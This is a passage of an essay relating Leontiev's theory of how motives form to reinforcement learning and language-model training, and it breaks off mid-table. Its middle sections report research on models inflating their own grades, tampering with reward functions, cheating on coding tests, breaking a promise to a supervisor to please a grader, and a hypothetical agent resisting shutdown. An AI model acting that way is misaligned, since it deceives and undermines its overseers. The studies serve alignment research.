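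The designers have needs, and these may develop as Leontiev described, since people often find out what they want from a system only when they see what it does. But the designers' needs explain why the network was trained, not what it pursues. Treating them as the network's own would repeat the mistake of explaining the spinner's presence in the mill by the demand for yarn.

### An agent that can be hungry

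The most promising candidate is an internal drive that someone builds into the agent. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a theory of this kind for animals. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and does not explain why food is worth more to a hungry animal. They derived the reward from the animal's internal state. Each regulated quantity, such as glucose or body temperature, has an ideal level called the set point, and the drive measures how far the animal is from its set points:

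drive = (sum over all quantities of |set point − current level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

In the simplest case there is one quantity, and *n* and *m* are both 1, so the drive is the distance between that quantity and its set point. If an animal is 5 units short of glucose and eats a meal that provides 3, it is then 2 units short, and the reward is 5 − 2 = 3. If it was only 2 units short, the same meal takes it 1 unit past the set point, and the reward is 2 − 1 = 1. If it was already at the set point, the reward is −3.

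Keramati and Gutkin need *n* to be larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1, to match what psychologists observe in animals. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a single gap counts as its square. A meal that takes an animal from 5 units short of food to 2 then gives a reward of 25 − 4 = 21, while one that takes it from 4 short to 1 gives only 16 − 1 = 15, so the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the hungrier animal is also 5 units short of water, its reward for the meal falls to about 10.

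They also proved that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable amount to the same thing, provided that the animal discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying the value of a reward by a factor γ, smaller than 1, for every step of delay. They worked in continuous time, but with separate time steps the result follows from rearranging a sum:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of all later drives

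The animal cannot change its starting drive, so it can increase the total reward only by reducing its later drives. If γ were exactly 1, the last term would vanish over any finite period, and the total would depend only on the drives at the start and end. An animal could then nearly starve in between without lowering its total reward, as long as it recovered by the end.

The theory also covers anticipation. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same because warming up early kept it closer to the set point. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic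 reinforcement learning* (2024) extends the approach to deep networks.

Such an agent has something very like a need in Leontiev's sense. The shortage is part of the agent's own state, exists before the agent has found anything that relieves it, and shrinks when the agent gets the right object. One could test whether the agent had come to seek food apart from the need by feeding it until the shortage was gone and seeing whether it still went out of its way for food. No comparable test exists for the CoinRun agent, because no number of coins satiates it.

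But the designer chooses the set points, and they stay fixed. The agent acts to return to them, so it follows the pattern from need to activity and back to need that Leontiev thought inadequate for people. Nothing in the equations would lead it to eat in order to work. The language models discussed below have no drive to return to a set point. Their developers reward them for responses, not for reducing a shortage.

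### Turner's argument about reward

Leontiev's claim that people pursue objects rather than satisfaction closely resembles an argument in AI research. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not make reward their main goal. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

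He considers a robot whose trainer presses a button to deliver reward whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Training then strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so. Early on, those computations deal with trash and bins, because those are what the robot encounters. Computations about the button do not yet occur, so training cannot strengthen them. The robot's first goals will therefore concern trash. Later it may learn how the button works, and then it can foresee that pressing the button for itself would gradually train it to press buttons instead of picking up trash. That would be a bad result by its current goal, so it leaves the button alone.

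One objection to Turner's view is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people do not usually make that their aim in life. Another objection is that certain algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replied that the proofs assume the algorithm takes account of every possible state, however remote. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

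The weakest step is the robot's refusal to press the button, because it requires an agent that already cares about trash beyond the current episode and understands its own training well enough to protect that concern. An agent that found the button by accident before it had either the concern or the understanding would learn to press it. Turner saw this and recommended keeping the button out of the AI's reach until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. The same reasoning explains the behavior of Leontiev's rats better than Leontiev did, since they had access to the lever and no goal that gave them a reason to leave it alone.

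Turner and Leontiev reach similar conclusions from opposite premises. Leontiev dismissed "reinforcement" as a trivial notion from Skinner's behaviourism, while Turner treats it as the whole mechanism by which an agent comes to pursue objects. Turner also concedes more to hedonism than Leontiev does, guessing in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

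Reward also cannot do what Leontiev thought emotions do. An emotion reflects how well a person is doing at pursuing their own motive, whereas reward does not depend on what the agent is pursuing. The critic in the CoinRun agent comes a little closer, because it registers whether things are going well before the outcome is known. But the critic estimates the designers' reward, and it had learned its own substitute for the coin, so the agent could be heading away from what the critic rated highly.

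### Planners, and systems that know about training

Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which an agent learns what to do without learning a model of the world to plan with. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is built to aim at predicted reward. Turner accepts that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical ideal of such an agent, but denies that real training leads to anything like it. He suspects that much depends on how much of the agent's computation is spent searching through plans as it acts.

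But a model-free training method can produce an agent that adapts to reward as a planner would. Suppose a network must choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the experimenter sometimes swaps them. A simple network that always pulled left during training will keep pulling left after a swap until further training changes its weights. A recurrent network, which remembers its recent choices and their rewards, can learn to switch after a few failures without any change to its weights. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on such problems and found that they could adapt to new ones with their weights frozen. Such a network steers towards reward when conditions change, so reward fits the definition of a learned goal. But pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network has no chance to choose reward over the task, and the experiment cannot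 show that it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

Language models raise a more serious problem for the argument, which assumed that a network early in training has no computations about reward for an update to strengthen. But pretraining includes a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward. In a December 2025 follow-up, Turner withdrew that part of the argument and gave further reasons to think reward optimization more likely than he had thought in 2022. One is that a model may have learned from its training text that clever AIs try to get reward, and may then behave accordingly because it represents itself as a clever AI. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer by itself.

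Varied training may make the pursuit of reward more likely. A trick for solving mazes is reinforced only by mazes, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by every kind of task. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this in a mathematical toy model. With diverse enough training, reasoning about reward can dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be. A comment on the post adds that learning in one environment must carry over to the others. Although simplified, the model gives a mechanism that is missing from Turner's trash-collecting robot, which has only one task.

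### Do language models pursue reward or approval?

Turner thinks that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by a route its designers did not intend, does not prove that models pursue reward, though many people take it as proof. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass the tests has found an unintended way of doing the task. A reward optimizer would go after the reward signal itself, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it. Turner points to Anthropic's study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which led a model through a series of tasks towards this kind of tampering. By his count, the model changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a badly specified reward during training from cheating on a task set in a prompt, which a model can do when no reward is at stake.

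In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a model gives an answer and grades it between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. A grade of 1 therefore gives more reward than an honest grade for an imperfect answer, and the experiments found that models inflated their grades. This inflation is what we would expect from the update rule, but it does not establish that the model was pursuing reward, because the model may have learned only to write down a high number.

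The training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 provides more informative evidence. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published by OpenAI, examines the model's written reasoning at several points in a stage of training that aimed only to improve capabilities. Although this stage included no alignment tasks, the model remarked that its alignment was being tested in 20.6% of alignment-test samples, up from 2%. Reasoning about graders, rewards and monitoring in general also increased, even in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a task about falsifying records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but in an impossible coding task the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

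However, written reasoning is a poor guide to motives. Turner notes that when a model writes about getting a higher reward, it may only mean doing well, or may be repeating a phrase from its training data. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore tested how models behave when their beliefs about the grader change. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The two authorities had to disagree because, in earlier trials, models that learned only what one authority wanted had inferred that the others wanted it too.

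Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. For a late version of o3 from the same stage of training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late model already broke the promise in most cases before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it keep its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

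The researchers found the same trend in trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over one that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred or an invented European law required. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two of those others. The researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research had trained it in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. With another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

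This is much closer to Leontiev's examination test than the experiments with coins and mazes, because the model has learned what earns approval and can act on it. But the rising trend comes from one training run, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also partly failed a check, because a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four sets of tasks.

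Critics doubt that any of this amounts to pursuing a goal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) argues that if Claude Opus were trying to satisfy a user, or even a stupid judge, it would act on information about what would satisfy them, but in practice it seems to obey an "overpowering urge". Leontiev allowed for this possibility. He refused to call the tendency to repeat a routine or finish what one has started a motive, and compared it to the momentum of a runner who meets an unexpected obstacle. A reply to the critic cites the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. The reply is a good one for the late version of o3, because the model's behavior reversed direction when its beliefs about the grader changed, and mere momentum would not explain that.

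As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment cannot settle whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model's reasoning on such subjects becomes so convoluted that it permits nearly any interpretation. Models could plausibly think about how training affects them, since an October 2026 paper from Apollo Research reports that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour.

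These results also do not show that Leontiev was wrong about hedonism. A model that works for a grader's approval is more like a pupil who works for marks than a rat with an electrode. Marks are an object that other people have created, and Leontiev accepted that someone might pursue them. A model like the rat would take control of its own reward signal and neglect everything else, and nobody has yet found that ordinary training produces one.

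### How much of the step carries over

Networks that learn from reward alone do shift from undirected trying to pursuing a particular object, as in Leontiev's account. The agent starts with more or less random moves, comes across something that brings reward, and afterwards heads for it, or for something that happened to accompany it, even when the reward has stopped. Reward has the effect that Leontiev attributed to the first satisfaction of a need, but most of these systems have no need beforehand. Homeostatic agents do have needs, but those needs do not grow out of what the agents do in the way Leontiev thought human needs do.

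Language models differ from the account at an earlier point. They have already learned about nearly every human motive in pretraining, so reward does not have to reveal an unknown object to them.

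## How a means becomes a motive

Leontiev also described a way for motives to form that does not require discovering an unknown object. A person may already know that something is worth having, do nothing about it, and later come to work for it. If the same happens in trained systems, something an AI system does only as a means could become something it pursues for its own sake.

### The homework example

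The example comes from the 1945 essay in which Leontyev also imagined the student with the history book. A child in the first year of school puts off homework and gets distracted almost immediately after starting it. The child knows that neglected homework leads to a bad mark, that a bad mark will upset the parents, and that studying is a duty, but none of this is enough to get the homework done. Then an adult says the child can't go out to play until the homework is finished, and the child does it.

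A week or two later, the child sits down to homework without being asked. One day the child stops while copying something out and leaves the table in tears. When someone asks why, the child says the writing is untidy and will only get a pass or a bad mark.

Leontiev called the child's original reasons "only understandable" motives, which a person knows and accepts without being moved by them. He called the permission to play a "really effective" motive, which moves the person to act. In a mailing-list discussion of the passage, Blunden explains that the child grasps the understandable motive but that it has no psychological force. By the end of the story, the good mark has acquired that force.

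Leontiev says that in certain conditions the result of an action becomes more significant than the motive that induced it. The child works conscientiously to get outside sooner, but this also brings a good mark, and so the child's needs find a new object. He suggests that much of the art of bringing up children lies in combining the two kinds of motive and in giving more weight to a successful result at the right time. Adults therefore supply the inducement and also make the result matter to the child.

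This explanation doesn't specify the "certain conditions," which are its most important part. Saying that the mark became more significant to the child nearly restates what happened.

The example also does not quite fit Leontiev's general description of the process, in which a motive shifts to the aim of an action and the action becomes an activity in its own right. The aim of doing a sum is to find the answer, but a child who cries about marks is working for the mark, which is a further consequence of the homework. A better example would be a child who wants to know the answer even when nobody will mark it.

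It is also possible that no new motive formed. Leontiev says the child wanted a good mark from the beginning. Two weeks of practice make homework easier, so a wish that was once too weak to get the child started might now be strong enough without having changed.

Thirty years later, Leontiev still held that motives and aims differ at first and coincide only afterwards. He writes in *Activity and Personality* that this happens either because an aim acquires a force of its own or because a person becomes aware of a motive and turns it into an aim. He does not explain there what gives an aim this force.

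The distinction between understood and effective motives fits language models well. Pretraining teaches a model a lot about what graders, users and employers want, but does not necessarily make it act on those wants. Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader affected a late version of o3 much more than an early one. If both versions absorbed the invented documents equally well, training had changed how much the belief affected the model's behavior, which is what Leontiev meant by an understood motive becoming effective. However, this case has no equivalent of the promise of going out to play, because the model did not first work for some other reward and then discover the grader's approval as a by-product.

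### Leading activity

Leontiev thought that some new motives change a child more than others. He used the term "leading activity" for the activity on which the main changes at a given stage of development depend. New kinds of activity first appear within it, as learning first appears within play. Particular mental processes take shape in it, such as imagination in play and abstract thinking in schoolwork. The main changes in the child's personality also depend on it. It need not be what the child spends the most time doing. He thought that in the Soviet Union of his day, play gave way to study as the leading activity, and study to work or special training.

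He gave an example of a new motive that fails to become the basis of a leading activity. A preschool child who enjoys acting in games performs for parents and other adults. The performance goes well, and the child begins to care about producing something that succeeds with an audience. But afterward the adults stop paying attention, and the child's life goes on as before. Study does become a leading activity, because it suits what the child can now do and school keeps requiring it.

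The concept of leading activity adds little to an explanation of learned goals in trained networks. It does usefully suggest that a new goal may need continued support from its surroundings. Brown and Young's agents, for instance, became more attracted to a feature that appeared in both stages of training. But the update rule already implies that repeated reward will strengthen a preference, and a network has no changing place in society of the kind Leontiev had in mind.

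### Allport's functional autonomy

The American psychologist Gordon Allport had already proposed a similar process in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, so that any remaining connection is "historical, not functional". A man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has become a wealthy banker. A student may choose a course because the college requires it or because it meets at a convenient hour, and then remain absorbed in the subject for life.

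Allport's student is a better example of Leontiev's shift than Leontiev's own schoolchild, because the student comes to care about the subject itself. Allport's other evidence is more mixed. He cites rats that learned a habit while hungry and often performed it when full, and rats that kept taking a long path after learning a shorter one. Rats whose ears a researcher had irritated still cleaned them unusually often after the irritation had gone. Allport also mentions factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew a bonus.

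Leontiev would have attributed most of these cases to momentum. He was right to be stricter here, because a rat can keep scratching a healed ear without wanting anything from it.

William McDougall, who traced human motives to instincts, had objected to this sort of theory. If means could become motives, he argued, our most practised skills should motivate us most strongly, but people do not usually get dressed for the sake of getting dressed. Allport replied that only unfinished skills motivate us in this way. A novice driver wants to master driving, but the urge disappears once driving becomes automatic. Art and science continue to attract people because nobody ever completes them.

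The reply works reasonably well for people but not for most trained networks, whose tendency to perform a task doesn't weaken after they have mastered it. A designer can build an agent that loses interest in tasks it has mastered, for instance by rewarding it for encountering things it cannot yet predict, but then the loss of interest comes from the choice of reward.

### A longer wait for the same kind of reward

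In a 2007 discussion among activity theorists, David Kellogg raised a behaviourist objection. He argued that in all of Leontiev's examples, one could describe the difference between understood and effective motives as a difference in how soon reinforcement arrives. The child can go out to play as soon as the homework is finished, but the mark comes later. Perhaps the child has simply learned to work for a more distant reward.

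Reinforcement learning can make this objection exact. Suppose that homework has three steps, sitting down, doing the exercises and finishing, and that finishing brings a reward of 1. Many algorithms learn a value for each step, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. If the discount is 0.9 per step, the learned values are:

finishing = 1

doing the exercises = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

sitting down = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

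Sitting down has never been rewarded by itself, but an agent that chooses by these values will prefer it to any alternative with a value below 0.81. The same calculation can account for the tears. If an untidy page halves the chance of reward, the value of continuing with the exercises drops from 0.9 to 0.45 immediately, before a teacher sees the page.

Now suppose the reward stops but the agent continues to learn. After each step it applies this rule, with a learning rate of 0.5:

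new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × value of next step − old value)

No step follows finishing, so the value of the next step is zero there. The agent updates the steps in the order it takes them, and the values change as follows:

| Evenings without reward | Sitting down | Doing the exercises | Finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
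| 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The value of finishing falls first, because that is where the agent finds the reward missing. The drop spreads back one step each evening, so the value of sitting down doesn't fall until the third. If the only alternative is worth 0.5 and available only at the start of the evening, the agent will sit down five more times before it chooses the alternative. Someone who watched only the first few evenings might conclude that the agent had come to value homework for itself, although every value is on its way to zero.

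However, a longer delay alone does not explain the child's change. Adding a fourth step before the reward would lower the value of sitting down to 0.73, so a distant reward should be less effective than a near one. A behaviourist also has to explain why the mark began to work after it had failed. They can answer that a good mark could not reinforce homework while the child was not doing any. The promise of play got the homework done, good marks followed, and the marks then kept the child doing it. This account is more specific than Leontiev's remark about significance, and it explains the delay of a week or two equally well.

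The behaviourists thought that ever more remote stimuli could come to trigger a behaviour. On their view, an angler who has always fished in fine weather may want to go fishing whenever the barometer is high. Allport objected that this makes interests depend on chance, whereas people with an interest look for things that suit it and overcome obstacles to it. His objection has less force against modern value learning, because an agent that has learned values for many situations can move towards the ones with higher values and take a different route when someone blocks the first.

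The three-step model leaves out what the child knows. Suppose the school announces that it has abolished marks. A child whose behaviour depended only on learned values would keep doing homework for several evenings, until experience lowered those values. A child who knowingly worked for marks would ease off at once, like the student in the examination test who puts down the history book. A child for whom homework had become worthwhile in itself would carry on indefinitely. We can't tell from Leontiev's story which of these the crying child would do.

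### When persistence is uninformative

The calculation assumes that learning continues after the reward stops. Experimenters usually test trained networks with their weights frozen, so the networks cannot unlearn anything. The CoinRun agent would still run to the end of the level after a million attempts, however little reward it received. Such tests show what training produced, but not whether the goal would survive further training without reward.

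Even when learning continues, whether an unrewarded behaviour weakens depends on the algorithm. The simplest policy-gradient method multiplies the gradient by the reward instead of the advantage. A reward of zero then produces no update, so the agent can repeat the behaviour indefinitely without weakening it.

Group-relative methods, which developers often use to train reasoning models, have the same blind spot. The algorithm samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If every answer scores zero, then every score equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and reward causes no change. (Another part of the training objective, such as a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, may still change the weights.)

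With a learned baseline, if the baseline predicts a reward of 1 and the system gets nothing, the advantage is −1 and the update makes the behaviour less likely. In the earlier two-action example, this lowers the probability of going left. But if going right also brings no reward, each attempt to go right raises the probability of going left again, and on average the two effects cancel. The baseline also falls as unrewarded attempts accumulate, so the updates get smaller. The behaviour reliably disappears only if an alternative brings more reward.

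Persistence is therefore weak evidence of a new motive unless we know how the system was learning and what other rewards were available. The evidence would be much stronger if the system kept pursuing the old means while its weights were changing and a more highly rewarded alternative was available, and if it found new ways to achieve that means when the usual one stopped working.

### Whether rewards create or destroy interest

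Leontiev thought that an outside inducement could start a behaviour which other motives would later sustain. The best-known experiments on people seem to show the opposite. In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One or two weeks later, they put the pens out in the classroom and recorded who used them. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got no certificate and 18% for those who got a surprise, so only the promised certificate reduced later drawing.

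Lepper and Henderlong (2000) report that three laboratories in different parts of the world obtained such results in the early 1970s, with different activities and rewards. The rewards in these experiments were unnecessary, since people already found the activities interesting. Lepper and Greene (1975), in *Turning play into work*, used an inducement very like Leontiev's, a chance to play with attractive toys. Preschool children who expected this reward showed less interest in the activity afterwards than those who did not. Telling children that they were being watched on camera had a similar effect.

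Simple value learning does not predict this. Suppose that drawing is worth 0.5 to a child for its own sake and that a certificate adds 1. The learned value rises towards 1.5 and, when the certificates stop, falls back towards 0.5. It never drops below 0.5, so the child should draw at least as much as one who never got a certificate. The children must have been doing something more complicated, perhaps concluding that they drew only for certificates or feeling that adults were controlling them.

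Researchers still dispute how common the effect is. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Rewards reduced how much of the activity people did in their free time by 0.40 standard deviations when given for taking part, 0.36 when given for completing a task and 0.28 when given for doing it well. If the scores follow a normal curve, a reduction of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person did less of the activity than about 66% of the unrewarded people. The first two kinds of reward also reduced reported interest, but only by 0.15 and 0.17. Positive feedback increased both free-time activity and reported interest.

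Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded from their own analysis in 1994 that the harm was limited and easy to prevent. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by separating tasks people found interesting from tasks they did not. Rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on uninteresting tasks. The harm appeared when people expected a tangible reward for an interesting task and the reward depended only loosely on how well they did it.

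This removes most of the apparent conflict with Leontiev. Making play conditional on finished homework is the kind of expected, completion-based reward that reduced interest in the experiments, but the schoolchild had no interest in homework to lose. The disputed experiments were also mostly short laboratory sessions, whereas Leontiev was thinking of weeks. In a longer field experiment, published in 2016, George Loewenstein, Joseph Price and Kevin Volpp gave children at 40 primary schools a small reward for eating fruit or vegetables at lunch. Two months after the rewards stopped, the proportion of children eating them was 21% above its starting level in schools that had offered rewards for three weeks, and 44% above it in schools that had offered them for five. The rewards had a lasting effect, but we can't tell from the study whether the children had acquired a taste for fruit and vegetables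 or only a habit of eating them.

Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed partly from the research on rewards, gives a more detailed account of how outside demands become a person's own. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), which looks back at Deci's early experiments, notes that older theories could not easily explain why play and exploration occur without external reinforcement. Deci and Ryan call such behaviour intrinsically motivated, meaning that people do it out of interest or enjoyment. But much of what adults want from children is not enjoyable, and the theory describes how people take on such demands through a series of stages called internalization. People may act because of a reward or threat, because they would otherwise feel guilty or ashamed, because they accept that the activity is important, or because it fits with their other values.

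D. A. Leontiev argues that this theory and his grandfather's complement each other. In this theory's terms, the crying schoolchild has probably moved only one stage, and now works to avoid shame rather than to get permission to play. The child has partly adopted the adults' standard but shows no sign of accepting the reasons behind it or enjoying the work.

Deci and colleagues tested some of the conditions for internalization in an experiment published in 1994. Students did a deliberately dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. The experimenters varied whether they explained the task's purpose, whether they acknowledged that it might be boring, and whether they spoke in terms of choice or obligation. Students who received at least two of the three kinds of support were more likely to continue when they were free to stop, and those who continued longer tended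 to report more enjoyment and a greater sense of choice. Among students who received less support, those who continued longer tended to report less enjoyment and less choice.

An inducement is therefore most likely to create a new motive when the person has little interest at first, continues the activity long enough to get something else from it, and has been given a reason they can accept. It is most likely to destroy a motive when the person already enjoys the activity and starts doing it for a promised reward that carries little information about how well they did. These conditions are more useful than Leontiev's "certain conditions", but they come from research outside his theory. Several also depend on how people interpret a reward, which has no counterpart in an update rule that receives only a number.

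### Means that become ends in trained agents

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses the same possibility under the name "intrinsification", in which something wanted as a means becomes wanted for its own sake. It considers this feasible in AI agents because reinforcement learning resembles the way people learn from pleasure and pain. The resemblance makes the idea plausible, but it does not show how often intrinsification occurs or which means would become ends.

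*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that much of the research on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to other goals, tries to identify the conditions under which they emerge. For example, a system with almost any goal may have reason to acquire resources or to prevent people from shutting it down. How such means become motives is a later question, because evidence that a system does these things would not show that it had come to value them for themselves.

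The study by Marklund and colleagues comes closer, although it examines confusion between means and ends in the reward function. Their simplest example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the terminal state, where it receives a large reward and returns to the common state.

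Suppose the large reward is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a reward of 1 because reaching it is a sign of progress. A full cycle appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, but the agent can earn 1 per step by staying in the instrumental state forever. By the designers' real standard, it then loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

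Similarly, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed at the top of a ladder that it had to climb on the way to a key. Its reward function had been learned from human feedback and gave credit for promising positions as well as for success. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that people want to shut down. If they reward it for steps towards shutdown, it may stay switched on to keep taking those steps.

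In these cases an agent treats a means as an end because its reward function rewards the means itself. The agent on the ladder did not start out climbing to get the key and later come to prefer the ladder. If the fault is in the reward, correcting it and continuing to train may be enough to fix the behavior, but a goal that had become independent of reward might survive the correction.

The agent that collected useless keys is a closer match for Leontiev's shift, because keys had been useful only as a means of opening chests. But its weights were frozen during the test, and it may never have treated keys merely as a means. Brown and Young's agents kept some attraction to their earlier goal later in training, but that goal had been directly rewarded, so it had not started as a means either.

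Direct evidence for the shift in trained agents is therefore thin. An experiment would have to test the same agent at two points in its training. At the first, the agent should stop collecting keys when they no longer open chests, which would show that it wanted them only as a means. After more training with useful keys, it should go out of its way to collect useless ones, and keep doing so while it is still learning and could earn more reward by leaving them alone.

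## Personal sense and why the same act can form different motives

A child who does homework to be allowed out and a child who does it for good marks may write down the same answers. Leontiev thought they were doing psychologically different things, and that the difference affects what each child comes to want. If he was right, we cannot predict the motive that will form just by knowing the behaviour and the reward. We also need to know why the learner acted.

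### The same sum, done for three reasons

Personal sense is what an act or fact means to a particular person, given the motive it serves. Leontiev distinguished it from public meaning, which is shared by everyone who knows the language or the subject. In his example, a young man learns a historical date at school and understands its importance. Later he remembers it on a battlefield, where he is ready to die. He knows no more about the event than before, and may even have forgotten some of it, but the date now has a different sense for him.

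The same essay applies the idea to a child solving a homework problem. The child's aim is to find the answer and write it down. The child may be doing this to learn arithmetic, to avoid making the teacher angry, or to get out to play. Leontiev held that the aim is the same in each case but the action differs, because it has a different sense for the child. He called this a basic law of how actions develop.

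The law would be empty if the difference never showed in behavior. Leontiev's evidence that it does comes from the classroom. A teacher asks how many windows there are, though the teacher can see them, and a first-year pupil has to reply that there are three windows. One pupil explained that the teacher does not ask questions just to make conversation. A child taking part in a lesson talks differently from one telling a friend something. In the homework problem, the difference should show when circumstances change. If a friend offers the answer, we would expect the child who wants to go out to take it, while the child who wants to learn arithmetic has a reason to refuse.

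A whole occupation can also have a different personal sense for different people. *Activity and Personality* discusses the clerk in Gogol's story "The Overcoat", who copies official papers all day, then copies more at home for pleasure. Other clerks do the same copying but are indifferent to it.

Leontiev's law cannot hold for a network that receives only a reward, because the reward carries no information about why the developers gave it. But a developer can state a purpose in a language model's prompt. The model may then produce the same words through different internal computations, depending on the purpose, and training would strengthen whichever ones it used. Training the same output under two stated purposes could therefore produce different dispositions. AI researchers have tested this, though not with Leontiev in mind.

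### Sense-forming motives and the bitter sweets

People often act from several motives at once. In *Activity and Personality*, Leontiev calls a motive sense-forming if it moves a person to act and also gives the activity its personal sense. A stimulus motive adds motivation, sometimes with strong emotion, but does not determine what the activity means to the person. He gives the example of a worker under socialism, whose work gets its sense from its social purpose, with pay as only an added stimulus. This claim suited Soviet ideology, and he gives no evidence that workers saw their pay this way, but the distinction doesn't depend on the example. A nurse might look for a better-paid nursing job after a pay cut, but find the work pointless if it stopped helping patients.

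Leontiev thought motives form a hierarchy, in which sense-forming motives always rank above stimulus motives. He rejected Abraham Maslow's ranking, which starts with bodily needs and rises to knowledge and beauty. In Leontiev's view, a motive's rank depends on how a person's activities are connected, so the same motive can be sense-forming in one activity and only a stimulus in another. The higher motive need not be the one the person feels more strongly or is aware of, which makes the hierarchy difficult to measure.

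He thought the ranking of motives becomes visible when they conflict. For example, someone comes home from a successful day in a bad mood and eventually traces the mood to a colleague's success in a task they shared. The person had thought he cared about the shared result, but he had mainly wanted the success for himself.

The case known as the "bitter sweets" shows such a collision in a preschool child. An experimenter asked the child to get an out-of-reach object without leaving his place, then secretly watched from the next room. After several failed attempts, the child got up, took the object and went quietly back. The experimenter returned, praised him and offered him a piece of chocolate. The child refused it and, when the experimenter asked why, began to cry.

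Leontiev explained that the child acted from two motives, one concerning the experimenter and the other concerning the object and the reward. They did not conflict while the child was fetching the object. The child's relation to the experimenter took precedence only when the experimenter came back, and the chocolate then acquired a bitter personal sense. Leontiev saw this as an early sign of a personality forming, and compared it to pangs of conscience.

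The child might also have cried because he was afraid the experimenter would find out. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to test a child who had cheated but was sure nobody could ever know. Leontiev does not describe such a control or report how many children reacted this way.

On either explanation, the chocolate did not work as a reward normally does in reinforcement learning. If a policy-gradient algorithm had scored the chocolate as better than expected, it would have made getting up more likely next time. It would have made the same update whether the system had solved the problem or broken the rule. Developers face this difficulty when a model earns reward by cheating and they need to know what else it has learned.

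### Remembering a shopping list and standing guard

Soviet psychologists tried to show experimentally that children do better at the same task when it serves a purpose they care about. In 1948 Z. M. Istomina published a study in which children tried to remember a short list of words. In one condition, an adult simply asked them to remember the list. In the other, the words were things to buy at a pretend shop, and the child had to go there and ask for them. The figures usually quoted for the average number of words recalled are:

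| Age | Asked to remember | Shopping game |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
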